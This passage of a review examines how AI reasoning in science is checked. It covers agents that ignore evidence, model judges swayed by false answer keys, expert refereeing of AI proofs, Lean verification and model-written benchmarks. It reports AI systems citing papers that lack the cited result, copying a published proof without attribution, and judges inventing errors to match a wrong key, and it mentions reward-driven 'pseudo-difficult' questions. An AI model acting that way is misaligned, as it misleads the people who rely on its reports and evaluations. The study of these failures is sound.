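A scientific agent also has to decide what to measure and what to conclude from the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of agents in eight areas of science, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. In one task, the agent has a limited amount of a simulated solution and must identify the metal ions in it by adding reagents, doing flame tests and watching for colour changes.

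Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of the runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. In 68% of runs, the agent didn't use some of the evidence it collected. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and it revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it in only 26%. In a check of 25 runs, the labels matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time.

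These figures cover both successful and failed runs, so they do not measure how often a right result rests on bad reasoning. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may never have a reason to revise it. Agents also ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine work such as running a simulation, where they were most successful, compared with 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Across types of task, then, ignoring evidence is a poor predictor of a wrong result.

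Ríos-García and colleagues reply that when an agent reaches a correct result in this way, nobody knows how reliable it will be on the next problem. Their agents were unreliable on the harder tasks. When the agents had to identify ions or work out molecular structures, their chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. But the three models are now old, and newer ones may use evidence better.

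### Why the rates differ so much

| Work | What counts as a fault | Where the researchers looked | Share with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false step, even if corrected | 154 right answers to hard physics questions | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Failure of the supporting argument | The same 154 answers | 1% |
| Mang and colleagues | Unsound or unjustified working | Right answers to 32 selected mathematics problems | 14% to 48% |
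| Ríos-García and colleagues | Evidence collected and then ignored | Sampled agent runs, successful or not | 68% |

The definitions of an error partly conflict. Yeadon and colleagues counted a false claim that the model later withdrew, but not a missing justification. Mang and colleagues told their model judge to ignore mistakes that a solution corrects, but they counted missing justifications, such as a rule inferred from a few cases. A careful solution with one withdrawn mistake would therefore fail under Yeadon and colleagues' definition and pass under Mang and colleagues'. A correct solution that leaves out a justification could pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

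Fuller working also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. When Mang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with rubrics that rewarded sound working, its miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118.

A figure for "right answers with wrong reasoning" therefore means little unless we know how the researchers defined an error, how they chose the problems and what kind of task they used. For single-answer tests in physics, the 1% figure is the most relevant, and it suggests that a right answer from a strong model usually rests on a sound argument. The questions in that study had exact answers that were hard to guess, so lucky answers would be more common on multiple-choice questions.

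### Do experts agree on where the error is?

Before the main physics study, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the steps contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as a match. In the main study, 45% of solutions had an error. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time on whether there was an error, so 85.9% is well above chance.

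The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. If a model tries an idea, makes a false claim about it and then drops the idea, one annotator may see an error and another a normal part of solving a problem.

The main study had similar results. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated the labels for all of them. In 79.3% of cases, the physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution had an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

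Some scoring rules depend on exactly where the first error occurs. Suppose a rule gives one point for each step before the first error in a ten-step derivation. A marker who places the error at step 4 would give 3 out of 10, and one who places it at step 7 would give 6 out of 10, although both agree that the derivation is wrong. Marking the whole derivation right or wrong gives less detail but is more reliable.

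### Model judges trust the answer key

Test makers often use models rather than experts to mark steps. Steps are harder to check than a final answer, and CFE-Bench's grading comparison showed that a long solution can distract a model grader into missing even a wrong final answer.

Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models whether each solution had an error and, if so, where. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions a model flags and the share of sound solutions it passes. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The models averaged 0.637 without the reference answer and 0.796 with it.

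That looks like better checking, but a program that compared only the final answers would have scored higher still. It would flag the 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss the other 24 faulty ones, and pass every sound solution:

(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888

When the judges could see the reference answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the steps, the share fell by 8 points, which could be chance. The judges mostly used the reference answer to check the conclusion.

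The researchers then gave seven of the judges false reference answers and described them as correct. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference answer had found the exact step where the solution first went wrong. When given the matching false answer, the same judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

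Conversely, the judges invented errors in sound solutions to explain why they contradicted the false answer. The share of these solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new complaints they blamed a step in the middle of the working.

Judges that were more accurate without a reference answer were no less likely to be misled by a false one. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate without a reference, flagging 73% of faulty solutions and passing 96% of sound ones. But the share of wrong-answer solutions it flagged fell from 83% with no reference to 19% with a false reference that matched the solution's wrong answer.

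Real answer keys, including many of HLE's, contain errors. A judge may reasonably trust the key, but if a model's answer matches a wrong key, that judge is likely to pass the bad derivation. One precaution is to have the judge mark the steps before it sees the key. Judges that did this and could then revise their verdict found the exact step that was wrong in 42% of faulty solutions, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start and 26% when they never saw it.

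### What the written steps are evidence of

Even a perfect judge can mark only what the model wrote, and the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. They did match in older systems such as DENDRAL, a 1965 program that worked out molecular structures from mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not fit. DENDRAL followed explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every inference.

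A language model generates its working as text, just as it generates its answer. In the experiment by Mang and colleagues, the right answer was often among the model's most probable answers before it had written any steps. When arithmetic errors were inserted, the DeepSeek-R1 models often gave the right answer even though their written reasoning had ended with a wrong one.

A grader can still mark the working as an argument, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it, even if they guessed the result first. Marks for a derivation show whether the model can produce a sound argument, but not that it used that argument to get its answer. They are therefore weaker evidence of how the model will do on a problem whose answer it does not remember.

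### First Proof: experts mark the whole argument

In research mathematics, the argument matters more than the answer. Two problems in the First Proof challenge would not work as single-answer questions. One asks for a proof that a certain quantity equals √3, so the question already contains the answer. The other asks whether a certain space can be shrunk to a point, so a coin toss would be right half the time.

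*First Proof* (2026) proposed testing AI on questions that mathematicians have solved in their own research but have not yet put online. The first batch, in February 2026, was open to anyone and was not formally graded. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the results. Two or three referees read each of the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written it. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a further check. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof passed, meaning it needed minor revisions at most.

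The referees found that the systems often wrote out the routine parts in detail and passed over the hardest steps. Some proofs cited "standard arguments" for a key claim, or cited papers that did not contain the result. One proof in probability used a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample. A proof of the √3 problem relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved.

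The other three proofs of the √3 problem passed, but they followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, and two did not cite it. One copied parts of it almost line by line, including the labels. A pass for correctness shows that the argument is sound, but the main idea may come from someone else.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately in the third batch, in October 2026. Wrong proofs earned negative marks, so leaving a problem blank scored better than submitting a wrong proof. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 7 of the 10 problems right, and ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra and other models many times, got 9. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, notes that a solution with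 minor, easily corrected errors could still count as correct.

It is hard to find an easier substitute for this kind of marking. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes another system's run on the same ten problems, in which a language model compared the results with the published answers. The paper notes that these comparisons are not proof reviews. But the referees' reports can help test automatic checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the second-batch proofs, with 24 known errors, for this purpose.

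### Proofs that a program can check

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and it rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. This works even when the method is unusual, and the grader needs no reference solution.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to grade attempts at 68 open problems of the kind posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. In the first results, from 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and four other models solved none. These scores are not comparable with those from First Proof, whose problems human mathematicians had already solved.

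Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Suppose someone translating a theorem about even primes adds the condition that the prime is greater than 2. No even prime is greater than 2, so any claim about every such prime is true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, but the original theorem would remain unproved.

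Proofs can be released before anyone confirms that their formal statements match the original problems. In early October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with complete Lean proofs. When the paper was written a few days later, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched. Checking this is still a much smaller job than refereeing the proofs, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

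Most of science has no equivalent, because its arguments depend on premises about the world. Lean could confirm that a tolerance factor of 0.815 follows from a caesium radius of 1.67 Å, but not that this radius is wrong for a perovskite. Physicists also rely on approximations, such as treating ions as hard spheres, which they justify by experience or comparison with measurements. An experiment can show that a prediction is right, but the reasoning behind it may still be wrong, as with the violin mute.

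Expert refereeing would work in other sciences, but it would take a lot of experts' time. The second batch of First Proof needed 30 specialists to referee 39 proofs. *TheoPhysEval*'s agents made 500 attempts, so two referees per attempt would require 1,000 reports.

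## How does a model write a science test?

Tests need experts to write them as well as mark them. For the Leipzig test, 49 mathematicians wrote the 100 questions. A language model can do much of this work, from choosing a topic to producing the answer key.

Two early projects date from 2023, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published a collection of model-written questions about how language models behave, and LM-Examiner had a model write knowledge questions from its own memory. LM-Examiner's questions were easy. ChatGPT answered more than 97% of them correctly, according to *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024).

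Most newer systems follow roughly the same procedure. The model starts from a source, such as a recent paper, or from a skill that someone wants to test. It drafts a question and an answer key, and a second pass checks both. Then one or more models try to answer the question without seeing the key. If the question is too easy or ambiguous, the system revises or discards it.

The answer key is the hardest part of the test to write. If a model answers its own questions, the test can't reliably include questions it can't solve. To get a more trustworthy key, the model can take the answer from a paper, compute it with code, choose the answer first and write a problem that leads to it, or compare answers from several models or attempts.

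### Where the answer key comes from

Published papers contain answers that reviewers have already examined, but a model may misread a paper or pick out a claim that nobody can check. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested extracted answers by rerunning the papers' code. GPT-4o took ten findings from each of 22 papers on single-cell biology, and a second model assembled code for each finding from the scripts released with the papers. People then ran the code and kept the 41 of 220 findings (19%) for which the output matched the paper. The others were not necessarily wrong, because some needed extra information and for others the second model had invented the output of specialist software.

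Extraction can also take a statement out of context. One AutoBencher question, based on Wikipedia, asks what happened to the ammonoids, a group of shelled sea animals, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The listed answer is that they suffered a wave of extinction 10 million years before the main event, which doesn't answer the question.

When a question's answer can be calculated, the model can write a program and use its output as the answer key. AutoBencher does this for mathematics, and the models being tested must answer without the program. Crowd workers found errors in 3% of the mathematics questions and 7.2% of the science questions, whose answer keys came from articles.

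Code makes the arithmetic reliable, but the program may calculate the wrong thing. In the caesium lead bromide problem, a program that used the wrong radius would give a tolerance factor of 0.815 every time. The output may also be only a prediction. In one AutoSciBench item, the solver must use a program called MHCflurry to find which of 30 protein fragments a certain immune molecule is most likely to display on a cell's surface. The answer key is the fragment that MHCflurry ranks first. A correct answer shows that a model can prepare the data and run the software, but not that real cells display that fragment.

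A model can also choose an answer and simulate data that support it. Another AutoSciBench item imitates a CRISPR screen, an experiment that disables a different gene in each group of cells to see which groups die out. If cells without a certain gene disappear, the gene is probably essential. However, CRISPR cuts every copy of its target, and many cuts can kill a cell whatever the gene does. Claude Opus 4.8 simulated this effect, included some guides (the molecules that direct the cuts) that don't work, and made gene G015 the right answer. Read counts for four of the G015 guides fell from between 841 and 1,159 to 51 or fewer, while two others showed no consistent drop.

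The writer of a planted problem doesn't need to solve it, so the problem can be too hard for the writer to solve. The drawback is that the writer may know something the solver cannot infer. In the CRISPR item, the writer knows how strongly the simulation links cell death to gene copy number, but the solver has to estimate this from the data. If the data support more than one reasonable correction, another gene could rank first.

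A third item has the same risk. It asks how many of 45 DNA markers in a simulated tumour are unstable, meaning the tumour has changed the length of a repeated stretch of DNA. The writer simulated some markers as unstable and others as contaminated. In the published example, contamination adds new lengths, while instability only changes how common the existing lengths are. A solver who took every new length as a sign of instability would get a different count, and the files don't label the markers.

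The last source is agreement among a model's repeated answers. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchMaker, in which a model drafts a question and a key, then answers the question several times. If the most common answer differs from the key, the model compares the reasoning behind each and picks one. On mathematics questions, this check and a step-by-step self-check raised the score for correct keys from 0.66 to 0.99, where 1 is the level of a human-written test. A different model did the scoring.

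Agreement is less useful when the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each miss a faulty key 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them miss it is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20%, and the extra models have added nothing.

### Questions from published papers

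*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the figures in papers into questions about microscope images. It used 825 papers from 2023 to 2025 to produce 2,703 questions, each with an image. A filter selects pages with both an image and a caption, and drops about 95% of the text-heavy pages. To save money, the system sends a model only a small version of each remaining page. The model returns the coordinates of the figure, and a local program cuts the figure out of the full-size page.

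Gemini 3 Flash then writes a question with six options, any number of which may be right. An adviser model checks the question against six criteria, such as whether the wrong options are plausible, and sends it back for revision. One question shows islands of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on a metal surface. It labels the graphene Λ, the metal Σ₁ and a newly added element χ, which makes the source paper harder to recognise. One of the three correct options is that the new atoms slip under the islands from the edges.

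The model that writes the questions sees the paper's text as well as the figure, so an answer key may rest on evidence that the solver doesn't have. Four models rated a sample of 200 questions, and their average scores for answer correctness ranged from 4.03 to 4.81 out of 5. Those ratings don't show how many answer keys are wrong, and no human expert took part.

People had a larger role in *LG-Bench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 10,200 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and medicine. One model extracted concepts and the relations between them from recent papers, and assigned each concept a level of difficulty, from simple recall to evaluation. A second model wrote questions to match. Three more models voted on each question, and questions that failed the vote were dropped or sent to human experts. Four reviewers with PhDs compared questions with the source papers.

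LG-Bench's most unusual feature is a network that links questions with similar keywords. Sun and colleagues use it to tell whether a model understands a topic or has only scattered knowledge. A correct answer earns more credit if the model also answers the linked questions correctly, and the average credit over all questions is the coherence score.

In practice, the coherence score adds little to ordinary accuracy. If a model's correct answers were scattered at random, its coherence score would be roughly its accuracy squared. GPT-5's accuracy is 91.0%, which predicts a coherence score of 82.8%, and its actual score is 83.1%. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted score is 61.5% and the actual score is 62.0%. This is probably because each question has 586 links on average, so its neighbours cover too much of the test to represent one topic.

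### Questions from a stated goal

AutoBencher starts from a broad subject, such as science, and searches for topics that make a good test. GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, using Wikipedia articles that the models taking the test can't see. A second model answers the questions. GPT-4 then proposes five more topics, guided by the scores so far. For instance, if the second model scored 90% on events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, GPT-4 would look for topics more like the history of science. Topics must also be reasonably important, which for most subjects means a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

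After eight rounds, the system chooses the topic with the highest value of

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance between the models' scores and their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' scores and the scores that existing tests predict, so it is high when a usually strong model does badly or a weak one does well.

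One of the topics it found was the Permian extinction, on which Gemini Pro ranked seven places lower than expected. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the model's knowledge. They may well be right, but a search for surprising results is also more likely to pick out topics with faulty questions, and the question about the ammonoids comes from this set.

BenchMaker needs only a short description of the skill being tested and the question format. Its main idea is a way to estimate a question's difficulty. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to rate the difficulty of its own language-understanding questions, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the questions' actual difficulty. The correlation rose to 0.42 when they had the model answer each question several times and used the share of answers that differed from the answer key as the estimate. BenchMaker shows the model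 the hardest questions so far and prompts it to write a harder one.

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly every time is marked wrong every time, so the question gets the highest possible difficulty and may become an example for the next ones. As Yuan and colleagues added ways to make the mathematics questions harder, the error rate on the hardest group rose from 43% to 65%, but the score for correct keys fell from 0.99 to 0.92. They checked 80 BenchMaker questions by hand and found three wrong keys and three confusing questions.

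### AutoSciBench: write, solve, judge, revise

AutoSciBench writes tasks for agents that analyse data files. It plans each task at two levels. The *concept* sets the scientific area, the type of data and the abilities to test. The *recipe* specifies how to build the task, including where the data come from, how to hide the answer and how to verify it. An agent follows the recipe to produce the *task*, which consists of a question, its data files and an answer key. The first concepts come from human-made tests in each field and methods described in recent papers.

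Three separate runs then attempt the task without seeing the key. A judge reads their work and decides whether the question has one answer that can be checked. A checkable task counts as easy if all three runs solve it, moderate if one or two do, and hard if none do. If the task is not both checkable and hard, the agent revises the recipe and rebuilds the task. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row, it changes the concept. The process stops after at most ten rounds.

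In the first version of one task, the solver only had to count the different molecular tags in a sample. Biologists often attach a random tag to each molecule before copying it, so the number of different tags shows how many molecules there were originally. The revised version added sequencing errors, as in real data, so one molecule could appear under several slightly different tags. All three runs counted the altered tags as extra molecules and got the wrong answer.

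The system also keeps notes on which designs worked and uses them to propose new concepts. In a materials science experiment, using these notes to write questions cut the solvers' success rate from 66.7% to 35.0%.

Kim and colleagues ran the whole system with Claude Opus 4.8 and again with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, the same model wrote, solved and judged the tasks, and produced 50 in each of three fields. Ten models then took the finished tests, with these average scores:

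| Field | Human-made test | Written by Claude Opus 4.8 | Written by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Clinical imaging | no comparable score | 71.1% | 74.5% |

In the main published result, average accuracy on the tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote was lower than on the human-made tests, by 22.4 percentage points in computational biology and 25.5 in materials science. For GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, the differences were 5.7 and 18.1 points, and 5.7 points is only about three tasks on a 50-task test. The clinical imaging scores can't be compared in this way, because the human-made test has open-ended answers that a language model marks, while AutoSciBench requires an exact match. The biology comparison is also imperfect, because the scores on the human-made test came from its official leaderboard, where six of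 the ten models ran at a different or unstated reasoning setting.

Lower scores alone don't show that a test is better. The system looked for tasks that the writer's own model would fail, and a task with an unfair answer key passes that filter as easily as a hard task. To guard against this, the instructions forbid the judge, which can see the writer's plan, from treating the plan as proof that a solver could find the answer. But the judge is the same model that wrote the task, so it may not notice what the question leaves out.

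The scores are some evidence that the answer keys are sound. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, so a solver can reach the key on at least that share of them. Claude Opus 5 had the best average on Opus 4.8's tasks, at 81.8%, so more of those could be faulty. The materials science tasks also separated the models much better than the human-made test did. Scores on Opus 4.8's materials science tasks ranged from 21.3% to 90.0%, compared with only 92.7% to 97.7% on the human-made test. Faulty keys alone would not produce such a spread, because they would lower every model's score.

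Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rated the quality of all the tests, and on average they preferred the model-written ones in every field. But in materials science they gave the human-made questions 4.76 out of 5 for having a clear, checkable answer, compared with 3.49 for Opus 4.8's tasks and 3.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### The case for model-written tests

The most obvious advantage is low cost. With the small model GPT-4o mini, BenchMaker produces a question in less than half a minute for about half a cent. A full AutoBencher run costs about $15. Tasks with working data and software cost more. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) used agents to find and build software engineering test items at an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each. AutoSciBench costs far more, at $22 to $58 per question with Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because agents have to build and attempt each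 task repeatedly. At those rates, all 150 tasks cost about $5,300 with Opus 4.8 and $16,800 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures don't include a full expert check. Bouzenia and Pradel run every new item in a fresh environment, but they conclude that people still need to check whether an item that runs is also valid.

Models can also write questions on more topics than a small group of experts can. SPM-Bench's questions span 538 subfields, by its makers' count, and AutoBencher can test a narrow topic that no existing test covers.

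The strongest argument for AutoSciBench is that tests go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the tasks Opus 4.8 wrote, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.1 points on the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. Kim and colleagues propose using each new model to write and attempt the next set of tasks, so the test gets harder as the models improve.

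## Are model-written questions correct, and are they hard for the right reason?

A model that can't solve a question it has written also can't verify that its answer key is right. If it writes only questions it can solve, most of the keys will be right, but the test will probably be easy for other strong models.

When models train on questions they wrote themselves, the answer keys can quickly get worse. In *AERO* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote questions that became harder over five rounds. The paper tested using the model's most common answer to each question as the key. By the last round, only 35% of these keys matched the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

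Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write questions on American school science, and kept 2,228 after three other models had checked them. A co-author who had taught science for ten years reviewed 240 and found no wrong answer keys. But seven of the nine open-weight models tested scored above 90%, so the test could hardly separate the better ones. None of the reviewed questions had a graph or required interpreting data, although some of the school standards require these skills.

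Rewarding a model for writing difficult questions can make the questions worse. *RISE* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, warns that this reward can lead to "pseudo-difficult but meaningless questions", including some that can't be answered from the image. To prevent this, it uses a supervisor to check every question. However, the supervisor is the same model that solves the questions, so it may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

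The writer can avoid this problem by taking the answer from a paper, data or a program, or by choosing it before writing the question. For example, a model that can't factor a very large number can still multiply two primes and ask for the factors. *R-Zero* (2025) notes that in fields without such a check, it is still hard to ensure that the questions a model writes are correct.

A model can also build a large problem from small ones that it can solve. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this on simple tasks, such as finding the longest run in a sequence. As the sequences grew, the accuracy of the model's direct answers fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. When the model instead combined answers to smaller problems and a filter screened the results, accuracy stayed above 96%. The method was less reliable for short computer scripts, where accuracy fell from 90.6% to 80.6% over three rounds.

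### Do experts agree with the keys?

A model can write a bad question even when it knows the answer. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, had a system of AI agents rewrite 13 multiple-choice questions from an introductory mechanics course, changing the setting and the numbers. Nineteen successful runs produced 247 new questions, and they judged 89% of them complete and solvable as written. That share was 100% for abstract calculations, where the system mostly changed only the numbers, and 76% for conceptual questions.

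One faulty question asks for the distance from a drone's base at the origin to a signal at (4, 7), in megametres. The options are 11, 8, 7 and "none of the above". The model correctly calculated √(4² + 7²) ≈ 8.06, but marked "none of the above" as correct because 8.06 is not exactly 8. Wu and Ismaili consider 8 the correct answer, so a student who rounds to 8 would wrongly lose the mark.

A stricter check is to have experts answer the questions without seeing the answer keys. *SPARK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a collection of 234,000 questions meant for training models. One model summarized each source paper's main claim and supporting evidence, and wrote questions from that summary. A second model answered them without seeing the paper. A third compared the answers with the summary and discarded about 15% of the questions, mostly because the answer was inconsistent with the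 paper.

Two experts in each of ten fields then solved 30 of the remaining questions per field, 300 in all. After the experts resolved their disagreements, their answers matched the key on 271 questions (90.3%). Some of the 29 mismatches may be the experts' own mistakes, since the two experts had initially disagreed on 12 questions. But even if all 12 ended as mismatches in which the key was right, 17 mismatches (5.7% of all the questions) would remain.

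A check by models alone gave a slightly better result. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 20,000 of the questions, and another model judged that 93.3% of Gemini's answers matched the answer keys. A wrong key passes this check whenever the solver makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the key.

*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) took its answers from the source papers. Each of its 1,180 multiple-choice questions shows a molecule or reaction, states an observed effect, and offers four explanations based on different parts of the structure. One question asks why a rhenium compound is so durable. The wrong answers are its bromide, its carbonyl groups and a ring that contains zinc, all of which are in the molecule. GPT-5.1 worded the questions but was not allowed to add a cause that the paper didn't give.

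Eight chemists answered 600 of the questions before they saw the evidence from the papers. On average, they chose the answer marked correct 73.3% of the time, and at least five of the eight chose it on 94.0% of the questions. A chemist can miss a sound question on an unfamiliar topic, so neither figure measures the share of marked answers that are actually correct. One of the eight scored 94.1% within his own area and 42.3% outside it.

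Two or three chemists missed the key on 414 questions, and few of these questions are likely to have a second defensible answer. If a question had one, the chemists who missed the key would tend to agree on it, but they chose different wrong options in 77.5% of cases. Random choice among the three wrong options would give almost exactly this figure, if "different" means that the chemists did not all pick the same option.

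The difficulty also seems to come from the chemistry. Three models scored 74.0% to 78.5% on the 600 questions, but only 20.5% to 24.5% without the image, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 failed 140 of the questions, and at least five chemists had chosen the keyed answer on 125 of those. It failed 42% of the questions where fewer than five chemists chose the keyed answer, compared with 22% of the rest, so some of the questions with less agreement may be unclear.

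### What a 10% error rate does to scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 100 of them have wrong keys. A solver that gets every question right, and so never matches a wrong key, scores 90%. A model that scores 93% must have given at least 30 wrong answers that matched the key.

Now suppose that model A answers 99% of the 900 sound questions correctly and model B answers 96%. If neither matches a wrong key, A scores 89.1% and B scores 86.4%. The gap between them shrinks only from 3 points to 2.7, but the ratio of their error rates changes much more. B makes four times as many mistakes as A on the sound questions, while its measured error rate on the whole test is only about a quarter higher.

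Wrong answer keys can also reverse the ranking. If B matches the key's wrong answer on 30 of the 100 faulty questions, its score rises to 89.4% and it overtakes A. This is most likely when B or a similar model wrote the test.

All these effects are larger if the test maker keeps only the questions that models fail, because that raises the share of wrong keys.

### When only models have rated the questions

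Some model-written tests report no expert check of this kind. SPM-Bench, the microscopy test, used different models to write and rate its questions, while AutoSciBench used the same models for both. In *ChemExplain*, experts and a model judge, GPT-5.2, rated the same 600 questions from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality, which gives some idea of how far model ratings can be trusted.

The judge was about as strict as the experts. Its ratings differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.8 points on average, depending on the aspect. Both also rated 60 rejected questions 3.68 on average, although the experts didn't know the judge had rejected them.

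But high ratings are weak evidence that a question is sound, even when they come from experts. The chemists gave each of the 600 questions an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, including 36 for which at most four of the eight chemists had chosen the answer in the key before seeing the evidence. Reading an answer and the argument for it may make the answer more convincing, so the chemists' blind answers are a more useful check than their ratings.

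### BenchBench: comparing models as question writers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as writers of test questions. The researchers summarised existing tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know and believe). Each model then wrote new questions to fixed quotas for topic, format and difficulty. Some sets were in Chinese and some involved images.

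Ten models, including versions of all six writers, answered the questions. The results table has a row for each solver and a column for each writer, and each cell gives the solver's average score on that writer's questions. Each column compares the solvers on the same questions, while each row shows which writer's questions a solver scores lowest on and whether it scores higher on questions that it or a version of it wrote.

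The writers produced 16,669 questions. Automatic checks removed those with formatting errors, and a model judge flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Together these checks discarded 1,776 questions, or 10.7%.

Harder questions failed the checks more often. The writers labelled each question from L1, for simple recall, to L5, for long chains of reasoning. The checks discarded 4.3% of the L1 questions and 19.9% of the L5 questions. They also discarded 18.5% of the questions meant to trick models, compared with 8.1% of ordinary ones. These figures are consistent with answer keys becoming less reliable when a model tries to write harder questions. However, the judge saw some of the solvers' answers, so it may have mistaken a hard question for a faulty one when most solvers disagreed with the key.

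Zheng and colleagues also measured *discrimination*, which is how well a question separates stronger solvers from weaker ones. They calculated it as the correlation between getting the question right and scoring well on the rest of the test. Suppose four solvers answer three questions:

| Score on the rest of the test | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | right | right | wrong |
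| 80% | right | wrong | wrong |
| 50% | wrong | wrong | right |
| 40% | wrong | right | right |
| Discrimination | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |

All three questions are equally difficult, since half the solvers get each one right, but only A helps to identify the better solvers. B could be ambiguous, so that success depends on which meaning the solver happens to choose. C may have a wrong answer key that matches a common mistake, so that the stronger solvers lose the mark. A question that everyone gets right doesn't separate the solvers, which is why the school science test had low discrimination despite its sound answer keys.

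The six writers differed considerably:

| Writer | Questions discarded | Average discrimination | Questions with negative discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

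The average discrimination covers only questions that passed the checks and that a program could mark. Even so, writers with more discarded questions tended to have lower discrimination on the rest (correlation about −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many questions that look hard are really ambiguous or have unreliable answer keys. On this view, a writer that produces many obvious faults also produces subtler ones that the checks miss. Differences in difficulty probably don't explain the pattern, because the solvers' average accuracy was similar for all six writers, at 81% to 86%.

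The idea is plausible, but six writers are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to +0.38. Much of the pattern comes from GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest discarded questions and the highest discrimination. Among the other five writers, the correlation is only −0.15.

Two human raters checked only a small sample of the questions (146), and at least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of them (3.4%). The reported agreement rate implies that both raters flagged only one of those five, so this low figure is uncertain.

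The best writer also depended on the subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall but had the highest discrimination of the six on computer science questions in Chinese. *BenchBench* didn't cover physics or chemistry, so its results may not carry over to subjects where a question can fail because it leaves out a sign convention or choice of units.

### Is writing good questions a scientific ability?

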